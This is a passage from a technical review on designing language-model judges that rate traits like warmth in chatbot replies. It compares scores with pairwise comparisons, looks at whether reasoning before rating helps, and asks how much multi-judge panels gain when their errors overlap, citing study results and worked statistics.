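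Huang and Zhou's correction requires the true rejection rate. The builder of a trait judge could estimate the equivalent figure from a sample of human ratings. If people call 15% of 300 randomly chosen replies cold, the builder can set the cutoff so that the judge also flags 15%. With 300 replies, the estimate should be within about four percentage points of the true share.

Moving the cutoff doesn't help a builder who wants only the best few texts. In the smaller set, 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest separate score, so no cutoff could have picked out the top 20.

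### Order effects and amplified biases

Comparisons also introduce errors that scoring each text separately avoids, and correcting for a judge's preference for the first text doubles the number of judgments. Huang and Zhou point to evidence that language models' choices can form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and cite Tripathi and colleagues (2025) on the biases of comparative methods. Landesberg cites *The comparative trap* (2025), in which Jeong and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies the biased preferences of language-model judges.

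A small bias can have a large effect when a judge has to choose between two replies. Suppose the replies are equally warm, but the judge's impression of the longer one is 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the judge rounds its scores to the nearest ten, both replies will usually get the same score. In a pairwise comparison, if the judge's impression of the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, the longer reply will win 84% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model will put it 1.67 log-odds above the other. The same judge would give the same lead to a reply that really was 2 points warmer.

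Two judges that are both biased toward longer replies would therefore agree more often when comparing than when scoring. This could explain some of the agreement between Gemma and Qwen, but not why their comparisons also matched human rankings better.

Models' comparisons can be repeatable but agree only moderately with people's. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models compare arguments on 20 debate topics for their logic, rhetoric and reasonableness. Over three runs, the models changed their answers in fewer than 7.75% of cases. But the best model, Llama-70B, agreed with human choices at a kappa of only .49. Its Bradley-Terry positions correlated with the human ones at .33 to .48, depending on the type of correlation used.

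Only one person judged each pair, so errors in the human choices probably lowered these figures. Ocampo and colleagues asked only for comparisons, so their results don't show whether separate scores would have done better.

### Choosing by purpose

Expected scores are the better default for ranking many texts. In Licht and colleagues' study, they matched or beat comparisons at a fraction of the cost. If a model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a builder can average the scores from several runs instead. Comparisons are most useful for breaking ties that matter. A builder who needs the ten warmest replies out of 1,000 could score them all, then compare only those near the cutoff, presenting each pair in both orders.

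Ties matter less when a researcher is measuring a change, because even if a judge rounds its scores, a general rise in warmth will push some replies from 60 to 70 and raise the average. Scores also record how much warmer one reply is than another, whereas a simple choice records only which is warmer. Suppose training makes a chatbot's new reply seem warmer than its old one for 55% of messages. If the differences are normally distributed, a researcher needs about 780 messages for an 80% chance of detecting the change from choices alone, but only about 500 from scores.

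Comparisons would do as well as scores if seeing both replies removed more than about a third of the variance in the judged differences. Some of that variance is real, however, because training won't change every reply by the same amount. Asking the judge to grade the difference, as Kumar and colleagues did, preserves more information than asking it to choose one reply. Putting the new reply first for a random half of the messages cancels, on average, a constant preference for one position, so the researcher doesn't have to run every pair twice. With scores, the same version of the judge should rate the old and new replies, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the chatbot.

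Without human ratings, neither separate scores nor pairwise comparisons can establish how strongly a text shows a trait. Once the builder has those ratings, using them to correct separate scores takes less work than comparing every new reply with a set of reference texts.

None of the studies discussed here measures the intensity of a trait such as warmth with both scores and comparisons and checks the results against human observers, which is the test a builder of trait judges most needs. Both methods should have the same token budget, and the replies should include many that are close in warmth. Half the observers should score the replies and half should compare them, since a human scale built from one format may favor judges that use it. The model's scores should be expected scores on a 0–100 scale. If the gap that Kumar and colleagues found came mainly from their coarse scales, it should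 shrink with these finer scores. If it came from differences in how judges interpret "soothing", finer scores won't remove it, and comparisons may be worth the extra computation.

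## Whether judges should reason before rating

A builder can also spend extra computation on having the judge think before it answers. Researchers use the word "reasoning" for four different procedures:

- The prompt tells the judge to work through some steps, such as listing signs of warmth, and then give a score. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.
- The judge gives its score first and then justifies it.
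- The judge copies out the words that bear on the trait before scoring, as in the evidence-quoting protocols described earlier.
- The developer has trained the model to reason at length before answering, usually by rewarding correct solutions to math and programming problems.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it, so a justification written after the score can't have influenced the score. The numbered steps in a prompt may not match the order of the output. *BoRP* (2026) prints a prompt for rating dialogues that tells the judge to formulate a rationale in step 2 and assign a score in step 3, but the required output puts the score first. The order is deliberate, and *BoRP* calls the prompt "Score-then-Reason", but a builder who looked only at the steps would think the judge reasoned first. A model trained to reason is an exception,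 because it can reason in hidden text before writing the score, even when the output starts with the score.

Asking for a justification may still change the score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries and averaged 20 ratings of each. For coherence, the correlation with human ratings was .34 when the prompt allowed only a number, .56 when the model gave a number and then explained it, and .64 when it analyzed the summary first. They suspect that when a model is told to explain its rating, it gives one that is easier to justify.

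The wording of the prompt could account for some of the gain. When Chiang and Lee replaced the "score only" instruction with a plain question about how coherent the summary was, the correlation rose from .34 to .46, although GPT-3.5 still mostly answered with a bare number. Analyzing first was also not reliably better than explaining afterward. For relevance, the correlation was .51 when the model explained afterward and .44 when it analyzed first.

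### How reasoning could help or hurt

The chatbot in the earlier example sympathizes with the tenant but tells him to send the letter tonight. A judge that answers at once has to weigh these cues in a single step. If it reasons first, it can list the cues and then check them against the rubric. This should help most with long texts, where the cues are scattered, and with rubrics that contain rules.

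But reasoning can also commit the judge to one account of the text. Suppose that a judge answering at once puts .6 on a score of 80 and .4 on 50, for an expected score of 68. If it reasons first, it might write a paragraph about the firm instructions and then put nearly all its probability on 80, or write one about the sympathy and put nearly all of it on 50. The probability of a score s before any reasoning is, in principle, an average over the explanations r that the judge might write:

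p(s) = Σ p(r) · p(s | r).

Software that reads the judge's probabilities after one explanation gets only p(s | r), the probability of each score s given that explanation r. The expected score then adds little information to the score the judge prints.

The judge's explanation may also depend little on the text. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, argue that chain-of-thought prompting fails in subjective tasks such as recognizing emotions. They suspect that the prompt leads the model to retrieve a stock line of reasoning that the evidence barely changes. A trait judge with this fault would write a fluent paragraph about "a warm and supportive tone" for almost any polite reply.

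### What happens to the judge's probabilities

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much reasoning narrows a judge's probability distribution over scores. Four models scored answers from 1 to 9, with or without first writing a brief explanation. The answers came in pairs from MT-Bench and from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is labeled better. A judge was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a tie earned half a point.

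In every model and format that Wang and colleagues measured, the judge's probabilities were less spread out when it gave an explanation. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities, converted to a 0–100 scale, was 10.3 points without an explanation and 3.9 with one. When the researchers used expected scores, judging without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons.

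Most of that advantage came from small models. Dropping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by 7 to 11 percentage points for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, it did better without an explanation on only two of the five sets of texts. Averaged over the four models, dropping the explanation added 6.5 points when the researchers used the expected score, calculated from the model's probabilities for each number, but only 1.4 points when they took the most likely number.

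Small models needed to reason when they chose between two answers instead of scoring them. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench when it didn't explain its choice. A builder who switches a small judge from scores to comparisons should therefore test again whether it needs to reason.

Wang and colleagues used only one explanation per judgment, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. This method gives nearly the same result each time, so repeating the judgment wouldn't show how much the score depended on that explanation. If reasoning merely divided GPT-4o's uncertainty among possible explanations, the expected score would vary between explanations with a standard deviation of √(10.3² − 3.9²), or about 9.5 points. Averaging the scores from about 23 explanations per reply would reduce that to 2 points, whereas a judge that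 answers without reasoning would give the average in one call.

Results from Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that this calculation is too pessimistic for a strong model. In the rubric comparison described earlier, their judges wrote feedback before each score. The researchers also ran GPT-4o without feedback. The table shows how well the average score from five runs correlated with human scores, and how consistent those runs were (Krippendorff's alpha).

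| Prompt contains | Agreement: score only | Agreement: reasoning first | Consistency: score only | Consistency: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | .66 | .67 | .91 | .91 |
| Criteria only | .64 | .64 | .91 | .92 |
| Model answer only | .57 | .59 | .82 | .91 |
| Neither | .42 | .49 | .83 | .90 |

Explaining before rating made GPT-4o's scores more consistent across runs when the prompt lacked criteria, and hardly changed their consistency when it had them. GPT-4o apparently worked out similar criteria each time, and these brought its scores somewhat closer to people's.

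For a trait judge, this suggests that reasoning would help more with a prompt that gives only the trait's name than with an anchored rubric. But criteria that the judge generates also impose a theory of the trait, which is the objection that defenders of short prompts raise against written rubrics. The prompts without criteria also didn't specify which quality to rate, so the gain may be smaller when the prompt names a trait such as "warmth".

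### The interview study

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) did compare prompts of this kind for personality. It used interviews with 555 American adults, apparently the same ones as in the interview benchmark described in the first section. Interviewers asked about daily activities, a recent difficulty, how the person coped with it, and one bad and one good recent event. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 words. In the same session, participants filled in the BFI-10, which has two statements for each Big Five domain. Of the participants, 518 had usable scores.

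GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model rated each speaker on the five domains with two prompts, labeled "zero-shot" and "chain-of-thought". The highest correlation with the self-reports was .25, for conscientiousness, from GPT-4.1 mini with the zero-shot prompt. No correlation for any other domain exceeded .15. When the researchers sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, the zero-shot prompt produced exact matches most often in every domain. The chain-of-thought prompt made Llama's mix of low, moderate and high scores somewhat more realistic, but it didn't help Llama tell the speakers apart.

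Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps little because personality shows in tone and feeling throughout a conversation. Their printed prompts don't support a conclusion about whether it helps, because the one labeled zero-shot also has a heading for step-by-step reasoning and the same three steps as the other prompt: summarize the emotional tone, identify cues to the traits, and justify the scores in two or three sentences. The main difference is whether the transcript comes before or after the instructions.

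Both prompts also require an exact output format with five scores and no space for an explanation, so a model that followed it would have written no reasoning under either prompt. The study says that the zero-shot prompt asked for scores directly, so the printed version of that prompt may be a mistake. If it is accurate, the experiment hardly varied reasoning.

The models also predicted each person's answers to the ten statements, using a different prompt with no reasoning steps. The next table gives the best correlation any of the three models achieved. The reliability figures come from a separate test in which GPT-4o mini rated 50 people three times.

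| Statement | Best correlation with self-report | Reliability of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to be lazy | .27 | .75 |
| Tends to find fault with others | .17 | .86 |
| Is generally trusting | .15 | .92 |
| Does a thorough job | .15 | .93 |
| Has an active imagination | .15 | .90 |
| Is reserved | .05 | .90 |
| Is relaxed, handles stress well | .04 | .88 |
| Gets nervous easily | .04 | .91 |
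| Has few artistic interests | −.01 | .61 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | −.02 | .93 |

Even with the best model chosen for each statement after the fact, the correlations average only .10. Sociability had the lowest correlation despite having one of the two highest reliabilities. The highest correlation was for laziness, perhaps because people openly admit to putting things off, although its reliability was the second lowest. Llama's correlation for artistic interests was −.18, too far below zero to be chance. One table labels that statement "is full of energy", so the researchers may have mixed up some items.

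The researchers used a form of the intraclass correlation that measures the reliability of the average of three runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one run would have a reliability of only .34 for the statement about artistic interests. For agreeableness as a whole, the reliability would fall from .81 to about .59.

The amount of text made more difference than the choice of prompt. With the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations with self-reports were below .06. With 1,000 words, they reached .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did no better.

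### Gains on tasks with right answers

The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from tasks in which judges choose the better of two answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models, which can either answer at once or reason at length first. The models judged RewardBench pairs in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

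| Type of question | No reasoning | Reasoning | No reasoning, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Math, code and logic | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning before rating raised accuracy by 10.5 points on average and took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and took at least seven times as much computation.

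Large gains on math and code are weak evidence that reasoning helps a judge rate traits. A judge that reasons about a math problem can solve it and see which answer matches, but no calculation shows whether a reply is warm. On ordinary chat, which is closer to trait rating, the 4B model gained only one point. However, it had little room to improve there, and the smallest model went from 64% to 83%. Reasoning may therefore help a weak judge even when there is nothing to calculate.

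The safety results may be a better guide to anchored rubrics, because the judge has to decide whether a reply follows a written policy. On safety, the rubric helped more than reasoning did for both the 4B model and the 1.7B model (84% versus 72% for the 1.7B). Jayarao and colleagues don't give results for a rubric and reasoning together, which a builder with an anchored rubric would want to see.

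Their bias tests are also relevant to traits. When another model had padded out the worse answer, the 4B judge's consistency was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it. When the answers swapped places, reasoning raised its consistency from 83% to 91%. If this carried over to trait ratings, reasoning would make judges less likely to mistake length for warmth.

More reasoning doesn't always help, even when answers are checkable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades rose from .72 to .84 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at .84 when its reasoning increased from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof, which quadrupled the cost. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the corrections and new mistakes canceled out.

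*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* likewise found no difference in accuracy between low and medium effort for ten current reasoning models. It varied effort only when the judges marked exam answers as right or wrong, not when they rated sentiment or toxicity, and it had no condition without reasoning.

### Emotion and disagreement among readers

People often disagree about emotion in a text, as they do about traits. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict this disagreement. A model read a post and estimated the share of people who would say it contained, for example, positive emotion. Other tasks covered hate speech and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

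The researchers compared ordinary models, with and without prompted reasoning, to models trained to reason from the same base model. The table shows the average error in the estimated share when people were closely divided on a post and the prompt contained no examples.

| Emotion in the post | Ordinary model, no reasoning | Ordinary model, prompted reasoning | Model trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
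| Positive | .29 | .24 | .26 |
| Negative | .28 | .22 | .26 |
| Ambiguous | .22 | .19 | .25 |

Prompted reasoning reduced the error for all three kinds of emotion. Models trained to reason beat ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons across all the tasks and settings where readers disagreed, and making them reason longer rarely helped. They did better on randomly chosen posts, where readers mostly agreed. For positive emotion in those posts, their average error was .22, compared with .25 for ordinary models that didn't reason.

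Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a DeepSeek model trained to reason and one without that training gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. A trait judge that reasons this way might apply a rubric faithfully but be worse at predicting what ordinary readers would think.

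Ni and colleagues compared pairs of models, including the 70B Llama and DeepSeek models in the interview study. Of these two, only the DeepSeek model had been trained to reason. Llama's predictions correlated better with self-reports on six of the ten BFI-10 statements, and DeepSeek's did on the other four. The correlations are so weak that this difference is not evidence that either model is better.

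A builder can also ask the judge directly what share of readers would call a reply warm. In nearly all of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, such estimates matched how human opinion was divided better than tallies of ten answers sampled from the model. With this question, a judge could reason first and still report that readers might be split.

### Ties between texts

Reasoning can also make a judge give many texts the same score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested one prompt for checking clinical notes, with and without a reasoning budget. With reasoning, the judge gave 10 out of 10 to 45 or 46 of the 47 notes that contained no planted fault. That is the right result for sound notes, but a warmth judge that scored 47 friendly replies this way couldn't rank most of them.

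*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used five judge configurations to compare stories by a reasoning model with stories by another model. The judge that reasoned step by step produced the most ties, and reasoning didn't bring its choices close to those of human readers. The panel preferred the reasoning model's stories in 98.3% of the pairs it decided, while human readers preferred them 58.0% of the time, and all five judges shared the bias.

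By contrast, reasoning increased variation in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how particular people had answered a survey. It brought the variation in predictions closer to that in the real answers. For Gemma 4, the ratio of predicted to actual variance rose from .83 to .93. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, although reasoning took 3 to 21 times as long. These models were imitating people instead of rating texts, so the result mainly shows that reasoning doesn't always narrow the spread of scores.

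### Choosing a setting for a trait judge

If a model can answer immediately and its token probabilities are available, a sensible default is to skip reasoning and use the expected score computed from those probabilities. None of these experiments shows that reasoning improves agreement with observers' ratings of a trait, and the computation it uses could run a second or third judge instead. The case for reasoning is stronger when a small model compares pairs, or when a rubric has rules that depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

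Builders can't choose whether some models reason before rating. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, automatically adjusts how much it reasons. Builders using such a model should average the scores from several runs so that the result doesn't depend on one line of reasoning.

The 400 replies proposed earlier for testing rubrics could settle much of this. The test would need only two of the prompts, one with just the trait's name and one with anchors, each in three wordings. If three models scored every reply under each wording once without reasoning and five times with it, the test would take 43,200 calls. Reasoning should improve agreement more for the name-only prompt if it mainly supplies missing criteria, and more for the anchored prompt if it mainly helps the judge apply rules.

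## Whether more judges bring scores closer to human ratings

A builder who has judges score without reasoning first can use the saved computation to run more judges. A panel's average is usually more repeatable than one judge's score, but it is closer to human ratings only if the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose human readers would rate a reply 60 out of 100 for warmth, and three model judges score it. If the judges' errors are +12, −9 and −3, their average score is 60. But if the reply is long and all three judges score long replies as warmer than readers do, their errors might be +12, +9 and +15. Their average score would then be 72, and adding more judges with the same bias would not bring it closer to 60.

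### Counting judges whose errors overlap

Statisticians describe this loss as an effective number of judges. If k judges make errors with the same variance σ², and two judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the panel's average error is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Independent judges would need to number only

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

to do equally well. Nine judges whose errors correlate at .40 therefore count as 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1. Eighteen such judges count as 2.3, and no panel can exceed 1 / .40, or 2.5.

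The r in this formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, which a builder can calculate only with human ratings. The correlation between their scores is easier to get, but it will be high for two excellent judges because both are accurate, even if their errors are independent. If their scores correlate at .95, using that figure as r would count them as barely more than one judge.

Noisy human ratings also make the effective number of judges look too small. The builder calculates each judge's error by subtracting the human rating from the judge's score, so a mistake in that rating appears in every judge's error. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with a variance of .20, and the average human rating has an error variance of .10. The measured errors will have a variance of .30 and a covariance of .10, so they will correlate at .33. The effective number of judges will then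 appear to be about 2.5 instead of nine.

The formula also ignores constant errors, such as every judge scoring warmth 10 points too high.

### Nine judges on questions of inference

Kohli used ChaosNLI, an unusually good collection of human data in which 100 people labeled each item. In two of its three sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli counted the label most people chose as correct.

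Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 1,000 items from each set. They also chose the better of two chatbot answers in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Kohli marked each judgment right or wrong, correlated the models' errors and used the formula above.

| Task | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
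|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | .39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | .35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | .33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | .44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The majority vote never meaningfully beat the best single judge. For MNLI, Kohli also simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently, and that panel reached 94% accuracy. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while the simulation predicted fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

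Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Claude's and Gemini's errors on MNLI correlated at .60, compared with .44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Having the judges reason first raised the average correlation between their errors to .46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the human labels to find out which judge was best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking one at random. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

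Nine judges also shouldn't be expected to count as nine independent votes. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because people also make most of their errors on ambiguous items. The models still fell well short of that range. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 votes, so ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap in their errors.

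### Three ways to count 32 judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on the same three sets. By Kohli's definition, the panel counted as 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine models did.

That definition treats the most popular label as the right answer, which makes little sense when people are divided. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an ideal panel would divide the same way. Li and colleagues therefore also asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to match the human split as closely as the panel does.

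For this item, where people split 60%, 30% and 10%, one person's label has an expected squared distance from the human split of 1 − (.36 + .09 + .01), or .54. For the split among m people, it is .54 / m. If the judges split 90%, 10% and 0%, their squared distance is .09 + .04 + .01, or .14. This is the distance expected from .54 / .14, or about 3.9, people.

Based on averages over all the items, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

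Their third count, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gives much higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5 people. But judges can err in different ways and still have an average far from the human one. Li and colleagues construct an example with four judges in which variety rises by 14% while the squared error rises by 25%. A trait score should usually approximate the average reader's rating, so the count based on squared error is the one to look for. Relying on the variety of errors instead would make these panels seem equivalent to nearly twice as many people.

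Choosing judges who make different errors can still help a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with judges whose errors overlapped less. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. These swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought its split closer to the human one. The gains in accuracy are small, and finding the right swaps required human labels.

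### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

A builder might hope to get more from a panel by giving better judges more influence. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a way to do this for pairwise comparisons without human ratings. Their model, BT-σ, adds a parameter for each judge k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B) / σ_k)).

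A judge with a small σ responds strongly to differences between texts. If two texts' positions are 1.10 apart, a judge with a σ of 1 prefers the higher one 75% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so 63% of the time. Software estimates the texts' positions and the judges' σ values together. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows that each judge's influence on the positions is proportional to 1/σ, so the first judge has twice the influence of the second.

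Qian and colleagues report that BT-σ consistently did better than plain averaging on benchmarks for generated text, such as summaries. The estimated σ values closely tracked how often each judge's preferences formed cycles.

However, BT-σ, like other methods that weight judges by how well they fit the rest of the panel, can reduce the effect of noisy judges but not of an error that most judges share. For example, judges that always prefer the longer reply never produce cycles, so checking for cycles would not detect their bias.

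Kohli's attempts at weighting support this distinction. Weighting the nine judges by their accuracy, which required human labels, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across the four tasks, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. A method that used the correlations between judges' errors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The judges' individual accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so there was little to gain from weighting them. Weighting should help more when a panel mixes strong and weak judges.

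### From labels to ratings

Panels could be more or less useful for trait ratings than for these tasks. Averaging scores preserves small differences that a vote would discard. If one judge gives a reply 55 for warmth and another gives it 65, the average can be right even if both judges are wrong. But judges can more easily misread "warm" in the same way than "contradicts". The figure of about two effective votes is therefore not a reliable estimate for traits.

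*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is more relevant because its judges mostly rated essays, dialogues and chatbot answers on ordered scales. It compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In all seven datasets with ordered scales, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was .66 between judges and .31 between judges and human labels.

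The judges also shared mistakes. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Noise in the human labels may explain some of the gap in agreement. In four of the six collections with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than individual raters matched their colleagues. Essays by English learners were a clear exception, with a kappa of .18 for the judges and .50 for the raters. In six of the seven collections, all four judges also gave lower ratings on average than people did. Adding more judges like these wouldn't correct the low ratings, but a builder could correct them using a sample of human ratings.

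### Five traits in chatbot replies

The most relevant evidence comes from Contreras, who had both people and a panel rate traits in chatbot replies. The study used 25 models from 17 developers. Each model answered 20 user messages five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Raters said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with one statement for each of five traits:

- Responsiveness: the chatbot responded to the user's specific situation.
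- Deference: it deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgment.
- Boldness: it took an original approach.
- Guardedness: it held back from fully engaging with the request.
- Verbosity: it gave more information than the user had asked for.

Contreras derived these traits from how language models describe their own behavior, rather than using the Big Five. The rating task is still relevant here because judges and people scored how strongly each reply showed a trait.

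The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompt contained the five statements, four reference examples and a scale running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but it didn't describe what behavior should receive each score. For each trait, the software chose at random between the statement and a version with the opposite meaning, and reversed the score where necessary. No judge rated models from its own provider, so replies from ten of the 25 models had two judges instead of three. Contreras used the median of three scores or the mean of two.

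Contreras also recruited 151 people, who gave 906 sets of ratings for 300 of the replies. They used the same statements as the judges and first practiced on two replies with feedback. The next table shows how well judges agreed with each other and with people. The figures for judges and people on individual replies are intraclass correlations, and the others are ordinary correlations.

| Trait | Between judges, per reply | Judges and people, per reply | Judges and people, per model, same 300 replies | Judges and people, per model, judges' scores from all 2,500 |
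|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .83 | .51 | .78 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .66 | .45 | .53 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .53 | .42 | .62 | .59 |
| Boldness | .48 | .16 | .57 | .55 |
| Deference | .32 | .12 | .38 | .25 |

Contreras chose the 300 replies so that low, middle and high judge scores were all well represented. A wider range of scores raises correlations, so some of this agreement is probably stronger than it would be for ordinary replies. The last column avoids selection on the judges' side by using their scores for every reply, but the human averages still come from the 300. That column's figures are also imprecise because there were only 25 models. The 95% interval for guardedness runs from .18 to .84, and the one for deference includes zero.

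Even so, the panel did much better on guardedness than on deference. Noise in the human ratings would limit even a perfect judge to correlations of about .66 for guardedness and .45 for deference on single replies. The panel's correlations were .60 and .14. It came close to the limit for guardedness but reached less than a third of it for deference, so noisy human ratings don't explain its poor result for deference.

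Part of the explanation may be that many replies gave no evidence of whether the chatbot was deferential. One user planned to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, so the chatbot could easily defer or object. Another asked when the Roman Empire fell. Raters had to score both replies for deference and could not answer "no evidence". People chose the midpoint in only 5% to 13% of their ratings, so they must often have chosen one side of the scale for replies where the question hardly applied.

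Guardedness is easier to see. A user asked for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driver's license, and a reader can check whether the chatbot wrote the scene or left out the details. Contreras also found that people agreed with one another most about guardedness and verbosity.

### Did the judges confuse length with verbosity?

Each model's average verbosity score correlated with its average word count at .87 when the judges did the scoring and .44 when people did. Contreras concludes that the judges' verbosity ratings are "nearly reducible to length", while people give length only moderate weight.

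The difference is smaller after correcting for noise in the human averages. Their reliability for verbosity was only .31, which limits their correlation with any measure to about .56. Dividing .44 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .79, not far below the judges' .87. The uncorrected .44 is also imprecise, with an interval from .08 to .73.

Length is also reasonable evidence of verbosity when every model answers the same questions. A 300-word reply about how many litter boxes two cats need almost certainly contains more than the user asked for. Relying on length would be a more serious fault in a warmth judge. A builder can check for this by testing whether the judges score short, warm replies lower than people do.

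Contreras found a subtler possible shared error in the judges' responsiveness scores. The chatbots being rated had described their own behavior on a questionnaire. These self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings of the chatbots' responsiveness, but at only .18 with people's ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The judges and chatbots may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and comparing the judges with each other wouldn't reveal this.

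This evidence is only suggestive. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .04) in a test that didn't correct for the number of traits. A second test couldn't rule out that people, judges and self-descriptions all reflected the same underlying trait, with different amounts of noise.

### What more judges would have added

Contreras doesn't report how well each judge matched people on its own, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If judges are equally good and the builder standardizes their scores, the correlation between the average of k judges and human ratings is

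r_JH √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r_JJ)),

where r_JH is one judge's correlation with people and r_JJ is the correlation between two judges' scores. The expression under the root looks like the effective number of judges, but it uses the correlation between scores instead of errors.

For guardedness, the correlation between judges (r_JJ) is .83, so the average score of three judges should correlate with human ratings about 1.06 times as strongly as one judge's score does. The three-judge panel's correlation with human ratings is .60, which implies about .57 for a single judge and only .62 for an unlimited number of judges.

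Averaging helps more for deference because r_JJ is low, at .32. Three judges should correlate with human ratings 1.35 times as strongly as one, which implies a correlation of .10 for a single judge. But an unlimited panel would still reach only .18. These estimates are approximate because some replies had two judges and the figures come from different sets of replies. Even so, Contreras would probably have gained little from a fourth or a tenth judge of the same kind, and more from asking a clearer question about deference.

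The formula also shows when another judge is worth paying for. If each judge correlates with human ratings at .50, three judges together reach .52 when they correlate with each other at .90, and .65 when they correlate with each other at only .40. A builder with even a modest set of human ratings can calculate this before buying extra judgments for the remaining replies.

### Consistent judges that match people poorly

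Adding runs of the same judge helps even less when the judge already scores consistently. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the quality of 300 replies from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model. Each judge scored every reply three times from 0 to 100, using a rubric that described five score ranges. Nine people also scored the replies.

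| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | .28 | .34 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
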